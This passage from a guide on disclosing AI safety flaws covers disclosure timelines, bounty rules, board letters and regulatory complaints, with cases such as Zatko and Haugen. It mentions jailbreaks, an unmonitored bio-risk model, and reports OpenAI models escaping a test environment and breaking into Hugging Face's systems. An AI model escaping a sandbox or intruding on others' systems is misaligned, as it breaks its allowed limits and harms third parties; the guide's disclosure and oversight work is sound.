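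A company can add a warning or change an age rating much faster than it can retrain a model, so it makes sense to set a short deadline for telling the people at risk and a longer one for the repair. Project Zero no longer lets its publication date depend on whether a flaw is fixed, partly because it often took several messages to agree with a vendor on whether it was. That policy suits AI flaws well, because if a failure rate falls from 6% to 1%, the tester can report both numbers and let readers judge whether that counts as fixed.

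Different companies' models often share a flaw. Longpre and Appel point out that researchers often tell only one company, and the others never learn of it. Telling more companies protects more users but increases the risk of a leak. Project Zero doesn't share its reports with third parties by default, because it has seen leaks become more likely and patches slower when vendors shared them. But Willis found that a supplier's fix could take a long time to reach the companies that build its technology into their products, so Project Zero now gives early notice. An employee usually can't write to a competitor without permission, but they can ask their own company to do it and keep its reply.

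The biggest difference may be how easily an attacker can use the details. Before its latest change of policy, Project Zero argued that publishing a few unfixed vulnerabilities gave attackers little help, because each was usually only one part of a working attack and the rest took considerable skill. An attacker may need only to copy and paste a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Project Zero also observed that opportunistic attackers prefer disclosed flaws that take little extra work to use. Its argument for publishing the method on schedule is therefore weak for jailbreaks, even if it makes a strong case for having a schedule.

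### Longpre's proposals and what companies have adopted

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed a disclosure system designed for AI. The co-authors included people from Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. Longpre and Appel summarise the paper's three main proposals.

First, researchers would use a standard report listing the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. Second, developers would run disclosure programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and that let people report anonymously and follow the company's progress on the flaw. Developers would also promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they had broken the programme's rules.

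The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including data suppliers, model developers, app makers and government agencies, and eventually release it to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would decide how long to delay publication and handle requests for extensions. Such a centre could have taken Jones's report to Microsoft and OpenAI at once. The proposal does not explain how the centre would make a reluctant company respond, but a publication date outside the company's control would give the centre some leverage.

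Longpre and colleagues have since built the standard report into FLARE-AI. Developers have only partly broadened their programmes. OpenAI now accepts some safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action, but its public programme still excludes jailbreaks. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. Flaw A, the image generator that sexualises a nurse, might qualify, though the company could argue that retraining a model is not a discrete remedy. OpenAI also runs a private programme for biological risks that pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, double the earlier reward (OpenAI, 2026).

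Anthropic's main bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, which researchers can report by email instead. The bounty rules include a safe harbour and allow researchers to tell other companies about similar flaws in their products, which partly addresses the concern about shared flaws. But Anthropic also asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. The rules set no deadline for that permission, although they refer researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. Anthropic will soon give other vendors 30 days to fix serious flaws, and it should accept a comparable limit for its own.

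The closest thing to the proposed centre handles cybersecurity. CERT/CC used to host VINCE, a platform where researchers and vendors coordinated disclosures. On 17 September 2026 the US agency CISA launched a replacement that it runs itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

Some vendors now also have legal deadlines. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers selling in the EU to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days. Manufacturers file these reports through an official platform, and the reports do not replace an answer to the person who found the flaw.

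None of these programmes sets out protections for staff. OpenAI's announcement does not mention employees, and Anthropic's bounty rules have no clause for them. Anthropic's voluntary commitments include disclosure and bounty programmes for outsiders and a separate whistleblowing and anti-retaliation policy for employees. Keeping the two apart is reasonable, since a bounty could otherwise pay staff for flaws that it is their job to find. But it leaves employees without the accepted waiting time and the accepted way to publish that outsiders have gained.

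### What to make public, and when

An employee can build a timetable from the better policies. They can ask for an acknowledgement within three business days, go one level higher after 15 days of silence and allow 30 days for a decision. The repair can take longer, perhaps 45 to 90 days, if the company promptly warns the people at risk. If the company refuses outright, the employee need not wait out the remaining days.

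What is safe to publish depends on the stage and on how much the information would help someone misuse the product:

| Stage | That a flaw exists | Its effects | The method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company still has time to respond | Yes, with the product, report date and deadline | Not yet | No |
| The deadline has passed, or the company has refused to act | Yes | Yes, with the failure rate and advice for users | Only if nobody could use it to cause harm |
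| The company has released a fix | Yes | Yes | After a retest and about 30 days, if it no longer works on other companies' products |
| People are already being harmed | Yes, within seven days | Yes, with advice for users | No |

The table shows when publication is unlikely to do more harm than good. Whether an employee is allowed to publish depends on their contract and the law. Without permission or legal protection, they should put the same information in a confidential letter to the board or a regulator. The 30 days in the third row follow Anthropic's practice. Project Zero's objection to that delay is strongest when attackers can study the patch, which they usually cannot do when a model runs on a company's own servers.

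The method for Flaw A is the prompt "A nurse on a night shift", which gives an attacker nothing useful. Once the deadline passes, the tester can safely publish it so that parents and reporters can check the claim. Flaw B is the chatbot safeguard that fails in long conversations with minors. Parents need to know about this failure even if the company has no fix, but they do not need the wording that triggers it or the company's internal messages.

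Flaw C is an exception to the first column. Project Zero can safely announce that a flaw exists because every complex program has some, and attackers can't learn from the announcement where to look. But if a tester announced that a company had released a frontier model without its biological weapons monitor, attackers would know exactly which kind of misuse is unmonitored. The tester should keep even the existence of that flaw secret from the public until the monitor is running, and quickly report it to people who can order the company to switch the monitor on.

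## Taking the flaw to the board

A product manager can usually fix a flaw in their own product, but they can't investigate another department or hold back a launch that the chief executive wants. Directors can do both because they appoint and dismiss the chief executive. They can demand documents from anyone in the company, pay outside lawyers or engineers to investigate independently of management, and delay a product until they have read the findings.

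Directors are less well placed to judge the flaw itself. Most have other jobs, and few could tell whether a 6% failure rate is high for an image generator. If a tester sends them only the sexualised pictures from Flaw A, they will probably pass the pictures back to the product team. A letter reporting that managers have refused for three months to add a warning is more useful, because directors can overrule that refusal without knowing how the model works. Flaw C is the most suitable for a board, because directors can find out who approved releasing the model without its biological weapons monitor.

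### What a letter changes in law

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, as are most large US companies. Delaware's courts set out directors' duty of oversight in the 1996 Caremark case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how a claim against directors can get into court. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The court unanimously revived a shareholder's suit against the directors that a lower court had dismissed, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The board had no food safety committee, no regular process for management to report on safety and no schedule for discussing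 it, according to JD Supra. The shareholder alleged that the company's food safety failings had grown more serious before the outbreak, yet there was no record that the board ever discussed them, according to Mondaq. The directors argued that government inspectors already visited the plants, but the court held that following regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

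Blue Bell's directors faced a lawsuit over warnings that apparently never reached them. Directors who receive a tester's letter, by contrast, cannot say that nobody told them. If they do nothing and someone is later hurt, a shareholder who obtains the board's records can show when they learned of the danger. The court treated the failure at Blue Bell as a possible breach of the duty of loyalty, and Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

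Even so, few of these claims succeed. Willkie (2019) reports that the court recognised they are difficult to plead and even harder to prove. The shareholder has to show bad faith, so directors who read the letter, consult an expert and decide to keep selling the product are probably safe even if they turn out to be wrong. The shareholder must usually also persuade the court that the board is too compromised to decide whether the company should sue. Any damages go to the company, not to the tester or the people harmed. The Blue Bell ruling only allowed the case to proceed, and the parties settled before trial.

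The risk also has to be central to the business, as food safety is for an ice cream maker. A safeguard against biological weapons probably qualifies at a frontier AI developer. It would be much harder to argue that odd pictures from one of Microsoft's many products do. Microsoft is also incorporated in Washington state, whose courts don't have to follow Delaware's. So a tester should expect a letter to make directors more careful, but should not threaten them with liability.

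### Who receives the letter

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to act. It is part of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company's commercial arm, a public benefit corporation (a business that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit). Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured, the committee can halt a model's release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The agreement also requires the commercial arm's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. A tester can cite that rule if managers say a fix would cost too much.

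OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in September 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not the commercial arm's, though he can attend the commercial board's meetings and receives its safety information. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), he said the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and the article gives a chatbot that damages people's mental health as one example. Flaw B, the safeguard that fails distressed teenagers, should therefore fall within that remit. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced.

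Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony but doubts that the committee can keep up, because its members are part-time and the group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff.

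In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about this at the time. OpenAI's Compliance team decides which internal safety reports to refer upwards, so an employee with such evidence has good reason to write to Kolter directly.

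At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, power is more divided. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust's share is four of the seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written before the listing, noted that one of those four was vacant in early October and that the chief executive could still break a tied vote at that point.

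A majority on the board does not give the trust control over individual releases. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. The company's Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releases. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

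The best recipient at Anthropic is probably the board's safety and risk committee, which Sharma says helps oversee model safety and security. A letter addressed to the chair would go to Daniela Amodei, who is also the company's president. The trustees are worth copying in, and they become more important if the directors ignore the letter, since the trustees can replace most of the directors. An employee with a few shares cannot force the trust to act. Outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year.

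Microsoft has no body as specialised as these. Jones wrote to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which covers much more than AI safety. *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* records that he appealed to the committee's "charter, resources, authority, and independence". A board committee normally has only the powers that the full board gives it, so someone who wants a Microsoft product withdrawn should check the committee's current charter and address the full board as well.

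### Peiter Zatko's warnings at Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who had worked at the US defence research agency DARPA, became Twitter's head of security in November 2020. Four months earlier, hackers had taken over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and other famous people to promote a bitcoin scam. Twitter was also under a 2011 FTC order to maintain a proper security programme.

Zatko gave his account in a complaint to regulators in July 2022 and in Senate testimony that September. He said he had told executives that about half the company's staff could access live systems and user data, and that many servers ran outdated software. He also said executives told him to brief the directors on his first findings orally and not to give them a detailed written report.

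In December 2021, shortly after Parag Agrawal became chief executive, the board's risk committee received a presentation that Zatko considered misleading. By his account, it showed that 92% of employees' computers had security software but omitted the software's finding that about a third of the machines were insecure. Even if the 92% figure was accurate, it could have led directors to think the problem was nearly solved. Zatko objected to Agrawal in writing in early January 2022, and Agrawal dismissed him later that month.

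Twitter said it had fired him for "ineffective leadership and poor performance" and called his account a false narrative. There is little public evidence of what the directors did about his warnings. He had told them that security was poor, and an obvious next step would have been to question him without other executives present.

He then told the Securities and Exchange Commission that Twitter had misled its shareholders, and told the FTC that the company had never complied with the 2011 order. He also sent his complaint to the Justice Department. By then he no longer worked at Twitter, and he told senators that its leaders had misled even their own board. If he was right, another internal report would have had to go through the people he was accusing. It is hard to fault him for going outside the company too soon, because he had spent more than a year trying to fix the problems from inside.

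The regulators had some reason to take him seriously. In May 2022, before his complaint, Twitter had agreed to pay $150 million for breaking the same FTC order by using phone numbers and email addresses, collected for security, to target advertising. That does not prove his other claims. Musk cited the complaint when trying to get out of buying Twitter, but he completed the purchase in October. The sale made a Caremark claim against the old directors unlikely, because shareholders generally lose the right to sue on a company's behalf once they lose their shares in a merger.

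Zatko had far better access to directors than most testers will, yet executives still controlled much of what the board read. An ordinary employee has even more reason to send the figures directly to a director in writing.

### A letter that directors can act on

A director should be able to read the letter in five minutes and know what to decide. For Flaw C, the main text might be:

> Our newest model has been on sale since 2 November without the biological weapons monitor that our published safety framework requires. We have published no change to the framework. The server logs attached to internal ticket 5120 show that the monitor is off. On 3 November I told the product lead, who replied that the monitor would come "in a later release". I told Compliance on 5 November and have had no answer. I ask the committee to have the monitor switched on, or to suspend the model until the monitor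 is running. I also ask the committee to have someone outside the product team find out who approved the launch. Please tell me your decision by 16 November. If the monitor is still off then, I intend to report this to the California attorney general.

The evidence is on the company's systems, where the directors can have their own expert examine it. Quoting the product lead's reply shows them that management knows about the flaw. It also gives management's reason for leaving the flaw unaddressed, which a director will want to test.

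The board had the power to grant both of the letter's requests. Jones's three proposed inquiries were reasonable, but none would have changed Copilot Designer that month. He would have done better to ask first for the warning and the higher age rating, which the directors could have ordered within a week.

He also set no date for a reply and wrote to the FTC on the same day, so the directors had no chance to act first. A week is reasonable for Flaw C because people could already be using the unmonitored model. For Flaw A, 30 days would be fairer, since a committee may need to call a meeting and hear from the product team. The final sentence of the sample letter should describe a step that the tester has a legal right to take and intends to take.

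### How a letter to the board can fail

The most common reason a letter to the board fails is that the directors never read it. Such letters often go through the corporate secretary, who at many companies is also a senior lawyer, and the legal department may treat the letter as a possible lawsuit and reply only to limit the company's liability. That would have been especially awkward in Jones's case, because he was asking the board to investigate the legal department. A tester can address the letter to a named outside director, ask that nobody it criticises handle it, and request confirmation that the full committee has received it.

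Directors may also read the letter and side with management. Jones asked the Microsoft committee to investigate the company's dealings with OpenAI's board, and one of the committee's four members, Reid Hoffman, had been on that board until 2023. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors appointed to both boards run companies that are notable OpenAI customers. The court in the Blue Bell case gave weight to friendships in judging whether directors were independent, and a tester can do the same when choosing whom to write to.

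A board can have the legal power to overrule a chief executive and still be unable to make its decision last. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, so the episode is weak evidence of how a board would handle a flaw report.

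The letter can also put its writer at risk. A tester who tells directors that an executive misled them is accusing someone who may be able to dismiss the tester, as Agrawal could dismiss Zatko. A tester can still go to the board after being dismissed, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni did in October 2026 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, but by then has lost access to the systems and colleagues that could support the claim. It is safer to see an independent lawyer before sending the letter, and to describe what is in the logs without guessing at anyone's motives.

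## Choosing a regulator and writing the complaint

A regulator can demand a company's documents, question its executives under oath and take it to court, but only over laws that the regulator enforces. US federal law has no general rule that AI products must be safe. A tester who has given up on the company's own channels therefore has to work out which law the flaw breaks, since that usually determines which regulator should get the complaint.

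### What the FTC can act on

For a flaw in a consumer product, the obvious place to start is the FTC, as Shane Jones did. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the FTC (2025) sets out the tests for both in an overview of its powers. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead people.
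- It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The claim or omission is material, which the FTC's advice on advertising defines as important to a consumer's decision to buy or use the product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Its Policy Statement on Deception gives examples that suit AI flaws well, such as "sales of hazardous or systematically defective products or services without adequate disclosures". The FTC also treats a sale as an implied promise that the product is fit for its purpose, so a company can deceive its customers without making an explicit false statement.

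The test for unfairness is harder to meet. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. Consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. Under a 1980 policy, the FTC does not ordinarily count offence or emotional upset as substantial injury, though a small harm to a great many people can qualify.

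The difference matters for Flaw A, the image generator that sexualises a nurse on a night shift. If the tester complains that the generator is unsafe, the FTC has to decide how much injury the pictures cause, whether parents could have avoided it by supervising their children, and whether the product's benefits outweigh it, and the company can contest each point. If the tester instead complains that the company advertises the generator for all ages although six of 100 pictures from an innocent prompt were sexualised, the FTC can compare the advertisement with the test result. The claim is probably material, because most parents would want to know about the pictures before giving the product to a child.

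The company could still argue in its defence that reasonable people know AI makes mistakes, or that its terms of service warn about them. The first argument is weak when the failure rate is 6%, though it would be strong if the rate were one in a million. A warning buried in the terms of service rarely makes up for a prominent misleading claim.

A deception complaint also has a practical drawback because the company can settle it by changing the advertisement. That would be an honest fix for Flaw A, but it would do nothing about a danger to people who never saw the advertising, such as the missing biological weapons monitor in Flaw C.

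### What happens to a letter

Under the law, the FTC may investigate a complaint but does not have to, and its staff choose a few cases from a very large number of reports. The agency does not resolve individual complaints or tell the people who filed them what it did. Complaints made through its public website go into a database that other law enforcement agencies can search, so a tester who files that way should leave out anything that only a handful of colleagues could know. A letter from a lawyer to the staff who handle technology cases gives the tester more control.

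If the staff are interested, they can open an investigation, which the FTC normally keeps secret. Their main tool in a consumer case is the civil investigative demand. Journalists usually call it a subpoena, but unlike a subpoena, it can also require written answers to questions. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

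The FTC can use this power to obtain a company's internal test results, so a complaint only needs to describe the kind of document to request and its approximate date.

FTC commissioners can bring a case when they have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. Many companies settle by accepting an order, which the public can comment on for 30 days before the FTC decides whether to make it final. A company that contests the case can have a trial before an administrative judge, then appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. The FTC can also ask a court directly for an injunction.

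The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first act of deception under Section 5. It can seek fines if the company breaks one of the agency's rules or an existing order, as Twitter did before it paid $150 million in 2022. It can also seek them if the company knowingly copies conduct the FTC has already condemned in a contested case against someone else. After an administrative order, it can sue to recover consumers' money if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". Evidence that managers knew about a flaw is therefore valuable, even though the FTC does not need it to prove deception.

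The FTC has no reward scheme for whistleblowers, and the FTC Act does not prohibit employers from punishing someone for writing to the agency. The closest provision in the FTC's overview shields certain businesses, such as internet service providers and credit-reporting agencies, from liability for volunteering information about suspected fraud, but it was not written for employees. The FTC Whistleblower Act, introduced in 2021, would have created rewards and protection, but Congress did not pass it. Any protection for a tester who writes to the FTC has to come from another law.

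### The FTC's AI inquiries

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots, which talk to users like a friend or partner, affect children and teenagers. The agency asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they make money from users' attention, and what they tell parents about the risks.

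The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies must answer or risk daily penalties. The FTC was asking about problems like Flaw B, the safeguard that fails distressed teenagers in long conversations. An employee who knows that their company's answers left out a failed test has information the agency could hardly get from anyone else.

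The agency's 2026 investigation is more threatening for the companies because it concerns possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, and that it had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers the evaluation organisation METR. Outside evaluators as well as employees may therefore have to disclose what they know.

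On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. They covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies promised with what their staff knew, though it has not announced a legal theory. A spokesperson confirmed the demands but would not discuss the investigation further (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

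Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies it did not name. The demands went out on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. An investigation can evidently pressure a company long before anyone rules on whether it broke the law.

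No public account credits an insider's report with starting the FTC's investigation. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the disclosure did not trigger it. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and that the leaders had dismissed the warnings to protect launch dates. The article appeared months after the investigation opened but two weeks before the FTC sent its demands, so the employees' accounts may have influenced what the agency asked for. A confidential tip could also have played a part without becoming public.

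The FTC is already interested in AI safety incidents, but it also has political interests in the subject. Walker reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects to keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. A tester who files a complaint cannot control how the agency uses it, which is one more reason to limit the complaint to the test results and the company's own words.

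### How the other recipients compare

The tester can write to several authorities at once, but these differ in their powers and in how well they protect a source.

| Recipient | What it covers | Confidentiality | Reward | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Deceptive or unfair treatment of consumers | Investigations usually secret; no special scheme for whistleblowers | None | Can demand documents and testimony, seek orders and sue; fines mostly for breaking an order or rule |
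| SEC | False or misleading statements to investors | Strong; anonymous reports possible through a lawyer | 10% to 30% of the money collected, if the penalties exceed $1 million | Can fine companies and individuals and recover profits |
| State attorney general | Breaches of state consumer law | Varies by state | Usually none | Can usually seek fines for a first offence, and injunctions |
| California attorney general, under SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers; a large developer's breach of its own safety framework | Covered employees' reports exempt from public-records requests | None | Can seek up to $1 million per violation |
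| Congress | Anything | Depends on the committee and its staff | None | Can summon witnesses, publish evidence and change the law; cannot fine a company or order a repair |
| EU AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Strong; anonymous, encrypted inbox | None | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

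The SEC offers whistleblowers the best terms. They can report anonymously through a lawyer, but must reveal their identity to the agency before it pays an award. Awards are rare. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and made awards to 47 whistleblowers. Because the SEC protects investors rather than users, the tester has to show that the company made a false or misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable investor and, in a fraud case, that it did so knowingly or recklessly. The SEC can also act against companies that are not listed on a stock market, since they too can defraud their investors.

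State attorneys general apply tests much like the FTC's but can often seek heavy penalties immediately. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and awarded the state $375 million, according to a lawyers' letter released by Senator Chuck Grassley (2026). A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its October demands, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Lau and colleagues report that Florida's attorney general has gone further, asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. States vary considerably in their staff and their interest in AI, so the tester should look for one that has already brought a similar case.

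California's SB 53 creates a separate route for reports about frontier models. A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, to a federal authority or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The state's Office of Emergency Services also runs a channel open to the public, but only for critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by a loss of control over a model. The missing monitor in Flaw C has not yet led to such an incident, so the report should go to the attorney general.

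The EU AI Office's tool works in any official EU language, and its inbox lets the office ask follow-up questions and send progress updates without learning the person's name. The office is the only recipient in the table set up to keep an anonymous reporter informed. But it supervises only general-purpose AI models that companies have put on the European market.

### Frances Haugen's complaints to the SEC

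Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked on misinformation at Facebook (now Meta), left in 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal research and messages. With the help of Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit legal organisation, she filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, gave documents to Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*, and testified to a Senate subcommittee that October.

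Her complaints to the SEC compared Facebook's public statements with its internal findings. They did not argue that Facebook was bad for teenagers, which is not a matter for the SEC. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told Congress in March 2021 that research showed social apps could benefit people's mental health. An internal slide on Instagram, which Facebook owns, read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

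Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in the study, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The objection was fair but limited, since Haugen's case against the company did not depend on one slide. Still, anyone quoting a percentage to a regulator should make clear whom it describes, because the company will point out the omission if they don't.

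No SEC case against Facebook based on Frances Haugen's complaints is publicly known. But Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram after the *Journal* published the documents she disclosed. Within weeks of her testimony, a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people, and dozens of states sued Meta two years later. The SEC was still a good place to send the evidence because of its whistleblower protections.

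### The Meta researchers who went to Congress

On 14 May 2025 six current and former Meta staff gave Congress a disclosure about the company's virtual reality headsets and other products, alleging that Meta had suppressed research into dangers to children. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified publicly before a Senate subcommittee on 9 September. Two others, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, were still researchers at Meta and used the pseudonyms "Charlie" and "Delta". Their lawyers' letter, which Grassley attached to his questions to the company, gives the fullest account of what they did.

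According to the letter, when DeFriez and Sevedge raised concerns, managers opposed them and told them to avoid research that might expose Meta to liability under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). In one 2023 exchange, a Meta lawyer advised a researcher not to collect data showing that children were using the headsets, "due to regulatory concerns".

That instruction matters legally because many of COPPA's duties apply to a general-audience service only once the company actually knows that a user is under 13, so a company that avoids finding out may avoid the duties. Because the FTC enforces COPPA and can seek fines for a first violation, a complaint to the FTC based on this evidence could achieve more than a general one about child safety. Meta disputed the allegations in 2025, saying that critics had stitched a few examples into a false story and that it had approved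 nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, since 2022.

Congress gave the researchers a large audience, and Sattizahn later testified in New Mexico's case against Meta. The state had filed that case in 2023, so the disclosure did not start it, and the verdict does not show how much weight the jury gave his evidence. But his testimony suggests that a regulator already suing a company may need an insider as a witness more than it needs another complaint.

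The attempt to stay anonymous failed. The committee published the pseudonymous declarations, which described the two men's roles and their history of raising concerns. Journalists quoted a message someone had sent to DeFriez personally, and showed Meta the original when they asked for comment. The lawyers also believe Meta could identify the men from the titles of documents given to the committee, records of who had opened the files, and a watermark unique to each employee. Meta dismissed both men in 2026. DeFriez was told that a reorganisation had eliminated his job, but the lawyers call both dismissals retaliation.

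This is the lawyers' account, and Meta may have had other reasons. Even so, the two men could plausibly have been identified in these ways, and so could employees at almost any technology company. A tester who wants to stay anonymous should ask the recipient beforehand what it will publish and what it will show the company. The complaint should give the regulator a broad category of documents to demand, such as every test of a safeguard over six months, because a request for one file by its exact title can lead the company to the person who opened it.

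### Where to send the three flaws

Flaw A should go to the FTC, with a copy to a state attorney general. The tester has to show that the all-ages claim is likely to mislead a reasonable parent about something important. The advertisement and the 100 recorded trials prove most of that. Testing a few other everyday prompts, and reporting a count for each, would answer the objection that the nurse result is a fluke. The SEC probably wouldn't be interested, because odd pictures from one product are unlikely to affect an investor's decision.

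Flaw B calls for two complaints, since the company misled both parents and investors. The evidence about investors is best sent to the SEC. The tester has to show that a statement about the safeguard was false, that investors would have cared, and that the people who made the statement knew it was false or were reckless. Because states are suing over chatbots and children, a company would struggle to argue that investors do not care. The internal messages are the evidence that those people knew, and the tester should consult a lawyer before copying any of them.

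But the SEC cannot order anyone to repair a chatbot, and teenagers are at risk in the meantime. The tester should therefore file a second complaint with a state attorney general on the same day. This complaint has to show that the company's assurance would mislead parents, and the messages help but are not essential. If the product is a companion chatbot used in California, there may soon be a more direct claim. According to Lau and colleagues, the state enacted SB 1119 (Adam's Law) in September 2026, which requires operators to maintain crisis protocols and parental controls and undergo outside child-safety audits.

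Flaw C belongs with the California attorney general. The tester has to show that a large frontier developer did not follow its own published framework. To do this, the tester needs to cite the passage that requires the biological weapons monitor, provide evidence that the monitor is off, and show that the developer has not published a change to the framework. The tester does not have to prove that the monitor would have stopped an attack, or that anyone has tried one, so the complaint is much simpler than an argument about how dangerous the model is.

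If the company sells the model in Europe, the tester should also report Flaw C to the EU AI Office. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the tester would have to explain how the missing monitor relates to that duty. The tester should not go to Congress first, because a committee cannot order the company to switch the monitor on, and attackers would learn from a public hearing that it is off.

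### Senator Wyden's letter as a model

On 10 September 2025, Senator Ron Wyden (2025), an Oregon Democrat, wrote to FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson to ask for an investigation of Microsoft over a weakness in Windows. His letter is a good example of how to complain about a flaw that a company has known about for years and not fixed, although the case doesn't involve AI and a senator can expect more attention than an engineer.

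The flaw was that Windows still supported RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s, by default. Hackers who got into one computer on an organisation's network could use a technique called Kerberoasting to exploit this and crack the passwords of administrators' accounts.

Wyden then named a victim, the large non-profit hospital system Ascension. In February 2024 an Ascension contractor clicked on a malicious link in a search result. The hackers used Kerberoasting to reach the server that managed the organisation's accounts, pushed ransomware to thousands of computers and stole the data of 5.6 million patients.

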